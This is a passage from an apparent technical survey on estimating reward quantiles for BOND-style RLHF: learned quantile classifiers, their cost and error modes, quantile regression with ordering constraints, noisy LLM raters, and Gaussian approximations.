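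The alternative in BOND is to train a second language model to predict the quantile. This learned quantile model takes a prompt and a response and estimates the probability that a random reference sample would score no higher than the response. It is a binary classifier, a network that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Training it on one prompt changes its weights, so it also changes its predictions for similar prompts.

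### The loss function

Write $q_\theta(x,y)$ for the prediction of a classifier with weights $\theta$. Sessa and colleagues train it with the binary cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\mathbb{1}\{r(y') \le r(y)\} \log q_\theta(x,y) + \mathbb{1}\{r(y') > r(y)\} \log\left(1 - q_\theta(x,y)\right)\right].$$

For a fixed prompt and response, the first indicator equals 1 with probability $p$, the true quantile. The loss for a prediction $q$ and its derivative are therefore

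$$L(q) = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q), \qquad L'(q) = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The derivative is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above $p$, so the loss is smallest at $q = p$. A classifier that minimised the loss for every prompt and response would output the exact reward quantile.

$L(q)$ is an expectation over all possible reference samples, but one sample is enough for a valid training label. If the response scores at least as high as the sample, the label is 1 and the loss is $-\log q$. Otherwise the label is 0 and the loss is $-\log(1-q)$. The average of these losses over the random draw is $L(q)$, so the gradient from one sample is correct on average.

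A classifier usually computes its prediction by passing an unbounded score through a sigmoid, and the gradient moves that score in proportion to the label minus the prediction. If a response is at quantile 0.8 and the classifier predicts 0.7, this difference is 0.3 in the 80% of draws where the label is 1 and -0.7 in the 20% where it is 0. The score therefore moves up on average, in proportion to $0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.1$, which is the gap between the true quantile and the prediction.

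A single label gives little information about the quantile of its response, so the classifier has to average over the labels of many similar prompts and responses. To match the accuracy of counting over 16 samples, it has to pool at least 16 labels from cases with about the same quantile. But its output never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so the log quantile is always finite and responses that lose every comparison need no special rule.

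### One training step

Sessa and colleagues train the classifier and the policy at the same time. They don't spell out every detail, but a step for one prompt works roughly as follows:

1. The policy generates a response $y$ and the reference policy generates one sample $y'$. The reward model scores both.
2. The classifier reads the prompt and $y$ and predicts the quantile. BOND uses this prediction where it would otherwise use the count, and updates the policy.
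3. The comparison between $r(y')$ and $r(y)$ gives a label of 0 or 1, and a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss updates the classifier.

If the run also minimises the forward divergence, that part works as before, without quantiles.

The classifier starts as a copy of the reference policy, so it can already process articles and summaries but hasn't learned to predict quantiles. Its first predictions contain little information about the reward, whereas a count is informative from the first step. Sessa and colleagues don't describe a warm-up period in which only the classifier trains.

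### The XSum test

The experiment used the same summarisation task and T5 models as the counting experiments, with $N = 8$. One run estimated quantiles with the classifier, which received one reference sample per prompt as its label, and the other estimated them by counting reference samples. The evaluation used 32 samples per prompt to estimate each run's divergences from the best-of-8 distribution.

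Sessa and colleagues found that the classifier run reached "very comparable" KL divergences in both directions and similar log quantiles. They call the approach valid and promising but "quite naive". They suggest improving it by enforcing the reward order, using quantile regression or assuming a particular reward distribution.

The log quantiles are some evidence that the classifier learned something useful. In the earlier experiments, policies trained only on the forward divergence, without estimated quantiles, had lower log quantiles. If the classifier had predicted the same number for every response, it would have added nothing to that training signal, and this run's log quantiles should have been lower too.

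The experiment doesn't show how accurate the predicted quantiles were, because Sessa and colleagues compared only the trained policies, and a policy trained on noisy quantiles can still be good. They also didn't vary the number of labels per prompt, and they tested only one task, one value of $N$ and small models.

The most useful missing comparison is a run that estimates the quantile by counting, using the same single reference sample. QRPO trained good models on such counts when the reward was the plain quantile, so a classifier that did no better would be unnecessary there. There is more reason to train a classifier for the log quantile, because a count from one sample is useless in that case.

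### Measuring the accuracy of the predictions

A developer can check the classifier without knowing any true quantile. For each of a set of new prompts, draw two reference samples, treat the first as the response and the second as the comparison, and compute the cross-entropy loss. If ties are absent, the quantiles of the first samples are uniformly distributed, so a perfect classifier has an average loss of

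$$\int_0^1 \left[-u\log u - (1-u)\log(1-u)\right] du = \frac{1}{2}.$$

A classifier that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Any loss above 0.5 comes from errors in the predictions, and by Pinsker's inequality the mean squared error is at most half of this excess. A loss of 0.52 would guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.10 over all reference responses, which is about the error from estimating the quantile by counting with 16 samples.

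With 10,000 such pairs, the measured loss has a standard error of about 0.005. These pairs require 20,000 generations, made only once, which is few compared with drawing 16 samples for every prompt during training. The result applies only to responses from the reference policy, and the trained policy's responses may be harder to judge.

### What the classifier costs

The classifier reduces the number of reference samples per prompt from 16 to one, but it adds a second language model that has to run and train alongside the policy. If the policy, reward model and classifier are the same size, generating a response can be counted as one forward pass, scoring it as one and a training update as three. Estimating the quantile from 16 samples then takes 32 passes for each policy response. The classifier takes five passes, two for its reference sample and three for its update, which also produces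 the prediction. This is as much compute as two and a half reference samples, slightly more than the two that J-BOND uses.

The classifier does better on running time, because generating a text is slower than scoring it or training on it. If generation takes ten times as long as a forward pass, the classifier takes about as long as 1.3 reference samples. But it needs more memory, since its weights, gradients and optimiser state are stored in addition to the policy's. Sessa and colleagues report neither the running time nor the total compute of their two runs.

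The classifier also saves fewer reference samples when training includes the forward divergence. At $N = 8$, the forward divergence already requires eight reference samples per prompt, and a developer can reuse them for counting. The standard deviation of the quantile estimate for a median response is then 0.18, compared with 0.125 for 16 samples. Alternatively, the eight samples could give the classifier eight labels per response instead of one. Sessa and colleagues don't state the Jeffreys weight for this experiment, so it isn't clear how many reference samples the classifier run saved.

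According to the BOND paper, the classifier is mainly advantageous when a developer can reuse it or train it offline with a fixed number of samples. A developer who tries ten learning rates with the same reference policy and reward model could train one classifier and use it in all ten runs. With a budget of 160,000 reference samples, counting can cover 10,000 prompts with 16 samples each, while a classifier can learn from 160,000 different prompts. It can then make predictions for new prompts without drawing any more samples.

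Long responses also favour the classifier, because each reference sample then takes more compute to generate. A moving anchor makes the classifier less suitable, because whenever the anchor changes, the correct quantile of every response changes too and the classifier needs further training. In J-BOND this would happen after every training step.

### Errors that extra samples don't remove

A developer can make a count for one prompt as accurate as they like by drawing enough samples. A classifier can remain wrong because a network of limited size and training cannot fit every prompt exactly, and its errors tend to be similar on similar prompts. Suppose it overestimates the quantile of every summary that contains statistics by 0.1. Adding a hundred labels for one article with such summaries would hardly change a network trained on many thousands of other articles, whereas counting over a hundred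 samples would estimate the quantile with a standard deviation of at most 0.05.

Shared errors also don't average out during reinforcement learning, whereas counting noise does. If a classifier overestimates the quantiles of all summaries that contain statistics, every batch pushes the policy towards such summaries. So a classifier may do more damage than a 16-sample count even if their typical errors are equal.

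If the predicted log quantile is too high by the same amount for every response to a prompt, the optimal policy stays the same, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Errors that favour some responses over others do change the policy. The classifier makes such errors more easily than a count does, because it reads the text of the response and does not use its reward. It can therefore predict a lower quantile for the response with the higher reward.

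Training then tends to find responses that the classifier overrates, which adds a source of reward hacking beyond the reward model's own flaws. Training the classifier alongside the policy partly corrects this. If the policy starts to produce many overrated responses, the reward model scores them, they lose more comparisons than the classifier predicted, and the resulting labels lower its predictions. A classifier trained offline and then frozen doesn't get this correction.

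This problem gets worse as the policy moves further from the reference policy. A perfect best-of-8 policy is at most eight times as likely as the reference policy to produce any given response, so a classifier trained on reference samples has been trained on similar responses, though on fewer of the good ones. About 57% of the best-of-8 policy's responses are above quantile 0.9, compared with 10% of the reference policy's. A real policy can also start producing text that the reference policy would almost never produce, and the classifier's predictions for such text may be arbitrary.

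The logarithm magnifies errors in small quantiles, and the loss does little to prevent them. If the true quantile is 0.01 and the prediction is 0.05, the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by 0.025. If the true quantile is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.6, the excess is a similar 0.020. But the error in the log quantile is 1.6 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. A classifier can therefore have a low average loss and still penalize very bad responses far too little.

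### Predicting average rewards from the prompt

BOND's experiment assumes that similar prompts have similar reward distributions. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption directly in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* by predicting a model's average reward on a prompt before the model generates any response. They took 4,000 prompts, split equally between coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, and drew 32 responses per prompt from each of five Llama and Gemma models. They then fitted a linear model to half of the prompts, using each prompt's embedding (a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning) as input.

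On the other half, using an OpenAssistant reward model, the predictions explained between 46% and 59% of the variance in average reward, depending on the language model. Some of that variance was between the four categories. Within a single category, the predictions explained between 19% (Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics) and 50% (Gemma 1 7B on coding).

The number of reference samples such a prediction could replace depends on how much rewards vary within a prompt. If rewards vary as much within prompts as average rewards vary between prompts, a predictor that explains half of the variance in the averages estimates a prompt's average about as accurately as two reference samples. For a bell-shaped reward distribution, a typical error of that size would move the estimated quantile of a median response from 0.5 to 0.24 or 0.76. This is far less accurate than counting how many of 16 reference samples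 score below the response. However, the linear model is about as simple as a predictor can be and was trained on only 2,000 prompts, so a fine-tuned language model with more data might do considerably better.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out why the prediction might have failed altogether. A reward model trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt could add any constant to all the rewards for that prompt without changing the comparisons. This constant shifts the average reward but not the quantile, so in this respect BOND's classifier has an easier target.

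A quantile depends on the spread of the rewards as well as their mean. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) therefore trains one network to predict the mean and another to predict the standard deviation, using 64 responses per training prompt.

### Predicting success rates

When rewards are pass/fail, the quantiles for a problem depend only on the probability $s$ that the reference policy solves it. If ties count fully, a failed attempt has quantile $1-s$ and a successful one has quantile 1. A network trained to predict $s$ from the problem is therefore enough to compute the quantile of any attempt from its reward.

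Several groups have instead trained such networks to choose problems for reinforcement learning. Problems that a model always or never solves teach it little, so developers prefer those of intermediate difficulty. *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim et al., 2025) selects such problems with a learned value model. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) uses a much smaller network, called GPS. It takes as input an embedding of the problem and a summary of recent training results, so its predictions can adjust as the policy improves.

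Qu and colleagues also prove a version of BOND's argument for sharing information. Let $\hat s_{\text{own}}$ be the best possible prediction of a problem's success rate from the results on that problem alone, and $\hat s_{\text{all}}$ the best possible prediction from the results on all problems. Their mean squared errors satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat s_{\text{all}} - s)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat s_{\text{own}} - s)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat s_{\text{all}} - \hat s_{\text{own}})^2\right].$$

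The last term is never negative, so results from other problems can only help an ideal predictor, which is the case the theorem covers. A real network may not reach this optimum, and with enough samples for one problem, a plain count will be more accurate.

In experiments on mathematics and number puzzles, GPS needed up to 69% fewer generated solutions than a method that tests candidate problems by attempting them. On five mathematics benchmarks, the two methods reached the same average accuracy (56.5%) with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and GPS was 0.4 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model. GPS cut total training time from 30 to 16 hours for the smaller model and from 77 to 49 hours for the larger one.

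GPS also predicted difficulty better than MoPPS, an earlier method that keeps a separate estimate for every problem. The resulting models were 1.1 and 1.5 points more accurate, though GPS also selects more varied problems, and its results were substantially worse without that feature. Its predictions correlated with actual success rates on most new benchmarks, but the correlation was weaker on tasks far from the training data.

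These savings may not carry over to quantile estimation, because a quantile reward depends on the predicted success rate itself. To choose useful problems, a predictor only needs to rank them roughly by difficulty, and Qu and colleagues measure its quality by rank correlation. If every predicted success rate were 0.2 too high, the rank correlation would not change, but the estimated quantile of every failed attempt would be too low.

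*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a related method to predict a range of plausible success probabilities for a partly finished solution instead of a single value. A developer can then use a pessimistic estimate from this range when deciding how many solutions to generate.

### Combining a prediction with a few samples

A developer doesn't have to choose between a classifier and a count. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, combine a predicted average reward with the average over a few generated solutions. Their algebra applies equally to quantiles. Take a weighted average of the count $\hat p$ from $k$ samples and the prediction $q$, with weight $w$ on the count. If the prediction does not depend on those samples, the mean squared error is

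$$w^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{k} + (1-w)^2 (q-p)^2.$$

The first term is sampling noise and the second is the bias of the prediction. With the best choice of $w$, using the prediction reduces the error as much as $p(1-p)/(q-p)^2$ additional reference samples would. For a median response, a prediction that is off by 0.1 is worth 25 samples, and one that is off by 0.2 is worth about six.

The best weight depends on the size of the prediction's error, which is unknown in advance. Zhang and colleagues estimate the error from the gap between the prediction and the observed average. If sampling noise could explain the gap, they use the prediction alone. If the gap is larger, they give more weight to the observed average and generate further solutions, starting from four per problem and stopping at 16.

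In tests of a 4-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks, combining the prediction with four or eight solutions per problem gave better results than GRPO with 16, even when the method couldn't generate additional solutions. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the prediction, because runs with fewer solutions per problem used more problems per step to keep the total equal, and GRPO had a small KL penalty that the new method lacked. A GRPO run with four or eight solutions per problem would have been a better control.

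The predictor also required a lot of compute. The first version, *V0* (2026), was trained on success rates over ten attempts per problem, for hundreds of checkpoints of three models. The improved predictor trained for about 40 hours on 128 GPUs, or roughly 5,000 GPU-hours, while the policy trained on 32 GPUs. Using this much compute makes sense only if many training runs share the predictor, and Zhang and colleagues designed it to be shared. It takes as input 256 recent results from whichever policy is in training and adapts its predictions without any update to its weights.

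Training failed to converge with only one or two solutions per problem. Zhang and colleagues explain that such small samples often seem to contradict a correct prediction. Applied to quantiles, their rule would allow a gap of 0.5 with a single reference sample. If the classifier correctly predicts 0.7, the response still loses its one comparison 30% of the time. The gap is then 0.7, and the rule lowers the estimate to about 0.36. Four samples per prompt were enough to avoid this problem in their experiments, and a BOND run that trains on the forward divergence with $N = 8$ already draws twice as many.

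## Requiring predicted quantiles to follow the reward order

In the same appendix to BOND, Sessa and colleagues suggest two order-related ways to improve the classifier: requiring predicted quantiles to follow the reward order, and using quantile regression. They tested neither, so support for both comes from statistical theory and experiments in other fields.

For a given prompt, a response with a higher reward can't have a lower true quantile. But BOND's classifier sees only the text of the prompt and response, not the reward, so its predictions can violate this order. Suppose two summaries of one article have rewards of 1.2 and 1.5, and the classifier predicts quantiles of 0.70 and 0.60. At least one prediction must be wrong, for any reference distribution. In best-of-8, these predictions would give the lower-reward summary about three times the weight of the other, relative to their reference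 probabilities, when it should get no more weight than the other.

### Two kinds of order

An ordering constraint on quantiles requires that, among responses to the same prompt, one with a higher reward never gets a lower predicted quantile. Quantile regression predicts the inverse function, the reward at each of several quantile levels, such as the reward below which 80% of reference samples fall. Here the predicted reward must not decrease as the level rises. Statisticians call a violation "quantile crossing".

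The two constraints are closely related, because inverting an increasing function gives another increasing function. *Nonparametric quantile regression for twice censored data* (2010) describes how an estimated distribution function can decrease in places, so that naively inverting it produces crossing quantiles. Both constraints apply only within a prompt, because rewards for different prompts aren't comparable.

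### Fitting reward values with the pinball loss

Quantile regression uses an asymmetric loss, usually called the pinball loss. For a level $\tau$, a predicted reward value $\theta$ and the reward $r'$ of one reference sample, it is

$$\rho_\tau(r' - \theta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(r' - \theta) & \text{if } r' \ge \theta, \\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta - r') & \text{if } r' < \theta. \end{cases}$$

At level 0.9, a reference reward one unit above the prediction costs 0.9, and one unit below costs 0.1. This asymmetry pushes the prediction upwards until only a tenth of the reference rewards lie above it. If $F$ is the distribution function of the reference rewards and has no jumps, the derivative of the expected loss is

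$$-\tau\,(1 - F(\theta)) + (1-\tau)\,F(\theta) = F(\theta) - \tau,$$

which is zero when $F(\theta) = \tau$.

Sessa and colleagues cite *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) for this idea. In it, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues point out that single samples give unbiased gradients of this loss, so one reference sample per prompt is enough for training. Their verbal description swaps the two weights, attaching $\tau$ to overestimates, but their formula is correct and agrees with the one in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019). Code written from the verbal description would fit the 0.1 quantile of the reward when the developer wanted the 0.9 quantile.

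Applied to reward quantiles, the method would work as follows:

1. For each training prompt, draw at least one reference sample and score it.
2. Give the prompt to a network that outputs $M$ reward values, one for each level $\tau_i = (2i-1)/(2M)$. Add up the pinball losses and take a gradient step.
3. To estimate $p(y)$ for a new response, count the share of the $M$ values that are no higher than $r(y)$.

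Dabney and colleagues show that $M$ equally weighted points best approximate a distribution when they are placed at these quantile levels, which are the midpoints of $M$ equal intervals. They measure the error by the area between the two distribution functions. With $M = 5$, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the network predicts reward values of 2.0, 3.1, 4.0, 5.2 and 7.0 at these levels, a response with reward 4.6 exceeds three of the five values, so its quantile is 3/5 = 0.6. Linear interpolation between the values at levels 0.5 and 0.7 also gives 0.6.

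This would fix the fault in BOND's classifier, because the response affects the estimate only through its reward, and a higher reward exceeds at least as many of the fitted values as a lower one. The network never receives the response, so it also avoids the problem of a policy that writes text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Each reference sample trains all $M$ outputs, whereas in BOND it provides a single yes-or-no label.

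Crossing matters less here than one might expect, because counting the predicted values no higher than a response's reward gives the same result in any order. Suppose the network had predicted 4.4 at level 0.5 and 4.0 at level 0.7. A response with reward 4.2 would be both below the median and above the 70% mark, which is impossible, and interpolation would give no clear answer. But three of the five values are still no higher than 4.2, so counting gives 0.6.

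Dabney and colleagues also use a smoothed version, the quantile Huber loss, which replaces the kink at zero with a squared loss for errors smaller than a constant $\kappa$. This is risky for estimating $p(y)$ because smoothing moves the loss's minimum away from the correct reward value. If the rewards follow a bell curve and $\kappa$ is larger than their whole spread, the output for level 0.9 settles at the reward value for level 0.81. A developer would have to keep $\kappa$ small compared with the spread of rewards within a prompt.

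### Networks that can't break the order

A developer who prefers to predict the quantile directly can add the reward to the network's inputs and restrict the network so that its output never falls as the reward rises. One such network is

$$q(x, r) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(b(x) + \sum_j a_j(x)\,\tanh\big(c_j(x)\,r + d_j(x)\big)\Big), \qquad a_j(x),\, c_j(x) \ge 0.$$

A language model computes the coefficients from the prompt, and a function with only positive outputs, such as $\log(1+e^z)$, keeps $a_j$ and $c_j$ positive. Each term, and so the sum, then increases with $r$. BOND's cross-entropy loss works unchanged for training this network. Adding the reward as an input without restricting the signs would probably reduce violations but wouldn't rule them out.

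For quantile regression, the network can output the lowest reward value and then the gaps between neighbouring values:

$$\theta_1 = a(x), \qquad \theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \log\left(1 + e^{d_i(x)}\right).$$

Each gap is positive, so the values can't cross. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network*, use non-negative activation functions for the same purpose and develop a theory of the resulting estimator. Another way to get an ordered distribution function is to assume its shape (Section 7).

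These designs guarantee the order even when training uses a single response per prompt. Methods that correct predictions after they are made must compare at least two responses to the same prompt, or at least two levels.

### Sorting and isotonic regression

The simplest way to fix crossed reward values is to sort them. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, prove that the sorted curve is never further from the true curve than the original was, whether measured by average, squared or largest error. Suppose the true reward values at two levels are 4 and 5 and the estimates are 4.8 and 4.2. Swapping the estimates reduces the error at each level from 0.8 to 0.2. The proof holds however the estimates were produced, so it applies to any network, and it covers distribution functions as well as their inverses.

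Sorting the predicted quantiles often reduces error only slightly. In a simulation modelled on the earnings of 11,637 American men, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that sorting reduced the largest error along the curve by 2% to 14% and the average error by at most 3%. They also prove that the benefit disappears in large samples if the estimated curve converges to one that rises everywhere, because crossings then become rare. If crossings persist even with plenty of data, the model has the wrong form, and they recommend a more flexible one.

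Isotonic regression instead looks for the ordered values closest to the original estimates. For responses numbered in order of increasing reward, with estimates $\hat p_i$ and weights $w_i$, it solves

$$\min_{q_1 \le q_2 \le \dots \le q_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,(q_i - \hat p_i)^2.$$

The usual algorithm averages any neighbours that are in the wrong order and repeats until every pair is in order. For example, three responses, listed from lowest to highest reward, might have independent estimates of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75. The first two are in the wrong order, so both become their average, 0.375. The third is already higher, so it stays at 0.75. If the first estimate came from 12 reference samples and the second from 4, their average weighted by sample count would be 0.4375.

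Sorting the same estimates gives 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Which method is better depends on the true quantiles. If the first two are 0.30 and 0.45, sorting leaves errors of 0.05 and isotonic regression leaves errors of 0.075. If they are 0.37 and 0.38, isotonic regression is almost exact and sorting is off by 0.12. Chernozhukov and colleagues favour sorting for steep curves, and in their simulation it had up to 4% less error than isotonic regression. Responses from the reference policy are spread evenly over the quantile scale, which favours sorting. A well-trained policy's responses cluster near the top, where isotonic regression may do better.

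Isotonic regression is already used to adjust the scores of language models that act as judges. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that, among methods for this adjustment, isotonic regression best matched the distribution of human labels. The adjustment needs a set of human scores as a target, so the result provides little evidence about estimating quantiles from reference samples.

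### When the order saves reference samples

Quantile estimates computed by counting over the same reference samples already follow the reward order, so sorting and isotonic regression leave them unchanged. InfAlign, QRPO and the method of Amini and colleagues all store one set of reference rewards per prompt, so an ordering constraint adds nothing to them.

Estimated quantiles can violate the reward order when each response has its own reference samples. If two responses at quantiles 0.5 and 0.75 are each compared with four separate samples, the response with the lower reward gets the higher count of samples below it 13% of the time. Isotonic regression reduces the total squared error of the two estimates by 16% on average, and sorting reduces it by 19%, about as much as one extra sample per response would. With 16 samples each, violations occur about 4% of the time and the gain is smaller.

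Comparing both responses with all eight samples would halve the squared error, and the counts would follow the reward order without enforcement. The developer has already generated and scored these samples, so no new ones are needed. For counting estimates, sharing the samples is therefore better than enforcing the order.

Statistical theory leads to the same conclusion for large numbers of responses. If the $n$ estimates for a prompt have independent errors with mean zero and variance at most $\sigma^2$, and the true quantiles are in order, the average squared error of isotonic regression is at most a constant times

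$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2 V}{n}\right)^{2/3} + \frac{\sigma^2 \log n}{n},$$

where $V$ is the difference between the highest and lowest true quantile. The typical error therefore shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. If the true quantiles form only a few flat steps, as they do for a reward with few possible values, the squared error shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$.

The cube-root rate is slow. Suppose a developer draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, compares each with one new reference sample, and keeps only the wins and losses. For a response of median reward, the isotonic regression estimate then has a standard deviation of about $0.51\,n^{-1/3}$ when $n$ is large and the reward distribution is smooth. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 takes about 1,100 comparisons. Counting how many rewards in a shared reference set fall below the response's reward takes 100 samples for the same accuracy.

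An ordering constraint is more useful for a learned model, because errors from the network and its training can put predictions out of order even when responses share reference samples. The constraint removes errors that reverse two responses but not errors that preserve their order, such as predictions that are all 0.1 too high. The number of reference samples this would save in BOND is unknown because it depends on how often the classifier reverses responses, which Sessa and colleagues didn't measure.

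### Evidence from Atari games

Most reinforcement learning experiments with quantile regression and ordering constraints use video games. In these experiments, an agent learns to predict the distribution of its total future score after each possible action, which is called distributional reinforcement learning. Dabney and colleagues trained such an agent, QR-DQN, on Atari 2600 games. With the smoothed loss, its median score across games was 33% higher than that of C51, an earlier agent that learned probabilities for a fixed grid of possible scores. QR-DQN did not enforce the order of its predicted quantiles.

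Zhou, Wang and Feng (2020), in *Non-Crossing Quantile Regression for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the learned curves can cross, especially early in training, and add a constraint that prevents it. The evidence for a benefit is positive but has weaknesses. According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2020), extra results with a stronger agent, IQN, persuaded several hesitant reviewers, but the paper still didn't reproduce the baseline results accurately. One reviewer thought the unconstrained IQN's scores looked wrong compared with the original publication. Fan Zhou, the paper's first author, continued this work with other collaborators in *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a network whose predicted values never decrease as the quantile level rises.

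These results apply only partly to BOND. They show that a network can learn many reward values at once from single samples, which BOND would need. But a game-playing agent learns from targets that include its own predictions, so early errors can feed back into training. Reference rewards are fixed numbers, so a constraint that stabilises the agent's training may be less useful for learning them.

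Game scores also don't measure how accurate the predicted distribution is. QR-DQN chooses actions by the average of its predicted values, and sorting them leaves the average unchanged, so any benefit must come from better training or from exploration methods that use the spread of the predictions. To test whether the constraint helps with reward quantiles, a developer could train the same network with and without it and compare the predictions with counts from a few hundred reference samples per prompt.

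### Flat steps and the top of the scale

Isotonic regression gives equal quantiles to responses with different rewards. In the example above, the first two responses both get 0.375, so policy training does not favour the better one. If their true quantiles are 0.30 and 0.45, the second should have 17 times the weight of the first under best-of-8. Isotonic regression is also biased at both ends. The highest response has no neighbour above it to lower its estimate, so chance overestimates remain, while chance underestimates are averaged with lower neighbours.

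Quantile regression cannot distinguish between responses above its highest level. With ten equally spaced outputs, the highest level is 0.95, and every response that exceeds the corresponding reward value gets an estimate of 1. A perfect best-of-8 policy would produce such responses 34% of the time. With 100 outputs, the highest level is 0.995, and the proportion falls to 4%.

However, the extra outputs are harder to learn, because only one reference sample in 200 lies above the reward at level 0.995. To estimate the share above it to within 10%, the network needs the equivalent of about 20,000 reference samples from prompts with similar reward distributions. A developer could space the levels more closely near the top, where a large $N$ makes accuracy matter most, but an ordering constraint doesn't add any information to the samples.

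### When the reward itself is noisy

An ordering constraint assumes that the reward order is correct. For a deterministic reward model, this is true by definition, because $p(y)$ is defined using the model's rewards. Many developers instead ask a language model to rate each response, and its rating of the same response can change each time.

Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, measured how much a model's rankings of the same responses vary when it rates them repeatedly. They took 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, generated eight responses to each with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and had a larger Qwen model rate every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. They measured agreement between the 16 rankings of each prompt's responses with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all rankings agree and near 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 that they conjecture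 is necessary for stable training. For some responses the ratings had a standard deviation of about 4.5, close to the maximum possible on this scale, so the rater must have split its ratings between the two extremes.

Kendall's $W$ converts to an average rank correlation between pairs of rankings, $(16W - 1)/15$, which is about 0.59 at the median $W$. Part of the disagreement may come from the responses rather than the rater. All eight responses came from one model, and Patel and colleagues found that average ratings depended mainly on the prompt, so the responses may have differed little in quality. But reference samples for one prompt also come from one model, so quantile estimation faces the same difficulty.

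If true quality and rating errors are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.59 means that a single rating per response puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. The rating noise also pulls estimated quantiles towards the middle. A response whose true quality is at quantile 0.9 would be estimated at about 0.80 on average, and more reference samples wouldn't change this, because their ratings are noisy too.

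With such a rater, an ordering constraint can make a learned model worse. BOND's classifier predicts from the text, so it can average over rating errors on similar responses and may rank two responses correctly even when their ratings are reversed. A constrained model must follow the ratings, so it reproduces the mistake. One compromise is to penalise order violations during training without forbidding them. Another is to average several ratings per response before applying the constraint. By the same calculation, using four ratings per response instead of one would reduce the share of reversed pairs from about 22% to 12%.

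Patel and colleagues tested a similar remedy in training, taking the most common of up to 32 ratings for each response. With a baseline algorithm called MaxRL, the win rate against the untrained model on AlpacaEval rose from 53.2% with one rating to a peak of 54.6% with 16. On 805 questions, that difference could easily be chance. Their method, ODRPO, splits each rating into yes-or-no indicators, one for each threshold from 1 to 10, and normalises each indicator separately within a group of responses. Changing a rating from 7 to 8 then affects only one indicator. With a single rating per response, the two versions of ODRPO reached 56.9% and 57.2%. But within a group, a higher rating still never leads to a lower training signal, so ODRPO limits the effect of a rating error without correcting the order.

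It is unclear how much damage reversed pairs do. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) includes an analysis of GRPO in which rating errors can reverse the direction of an update when they are about as large as the real differences between responses. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that training on problems with checkable answers gave nearly the same test results in most settings when up to 30% of the reward labels were wrong. Tolerance for wrong labels varied between models and subjects, and this result for pass/fail labels may not carry over to ratings of open-ended text, where a rater's errors may consistently favour the same kinds of response.

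A reward model can also represent the variation between ratings explicitly. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) used the pinball loss to train separate linear layers that predict different quantiles of a response's ratings, on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model of the same size. Its output at level 0.8 is the rating below which 80% of the ratings for one response should fall, whereas the reward quantile $p(y)$ compares that response with other responses to the same prompt. If every rater gives a response exactly 6, all of its rating quantiles are 6, but its reward quantile could be anything from 0 to 1.

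## Assuming that rewards follow a Gaussian distribution

Counting uses only whether each reference reward is above or below the response's reward, so a reference sample that scores just below the response counts the same as one that scores far below it. If a developer knows the shape of the reward distribution, those distances carry information too. Sessa and colleagues mention assuming a shape in advance, such as a Gaussian, as a third way to improve their learned quantile model, but they did not test it.

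The simplest version needs no network. For one prompt, compute the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the $k$ reference rewards, and then

$$z = \frac{r(y) - m}{s}, \qquad \hat p(y) = \Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose four reference samples have rewards 1, 2, 4 and 5, which gives $m = 3$ and $s = 1.83$. A response with reward 4.5 has $z = 0.82$ and an estimated quantile of 0.79, close to the count of 0.75. Responses with rewards 5.5 and 7 both beat all four samples, so counting gives 1 to both, while the Gaussian estimates are 0.91 and 0.99. A response with reward −1 gets 0.014, so its log quantile is about −4.3 instead of minus infinity.

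$\Phi$ is increasing, so the estimates rank responses in the same order as their rewards. But unlike the true quantile, they depend on the scale of the reward. In the example from Section 1, with ten reference rewards from 2 to 9, a response with reward 5 has a quantile of 0.5. The Gaussian estimate is 0.45, and it drops to 0.33 if every reward is cubed. Reward models trained on comparisons usually convert the difference between two rewards into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. This fixes the scale of the rewards, but nothing in the training makes the rewards of reference samples follow a Gaussian distribution.

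### The sampling error when the assumption holds

Suppose the rewards really are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For large $k$, the error in $z$ is approximately

$$\hat z - z \approx -\frac{m-\mu}{\sigma} - z\,\frac{s-\sigma}{\sigma}.$$

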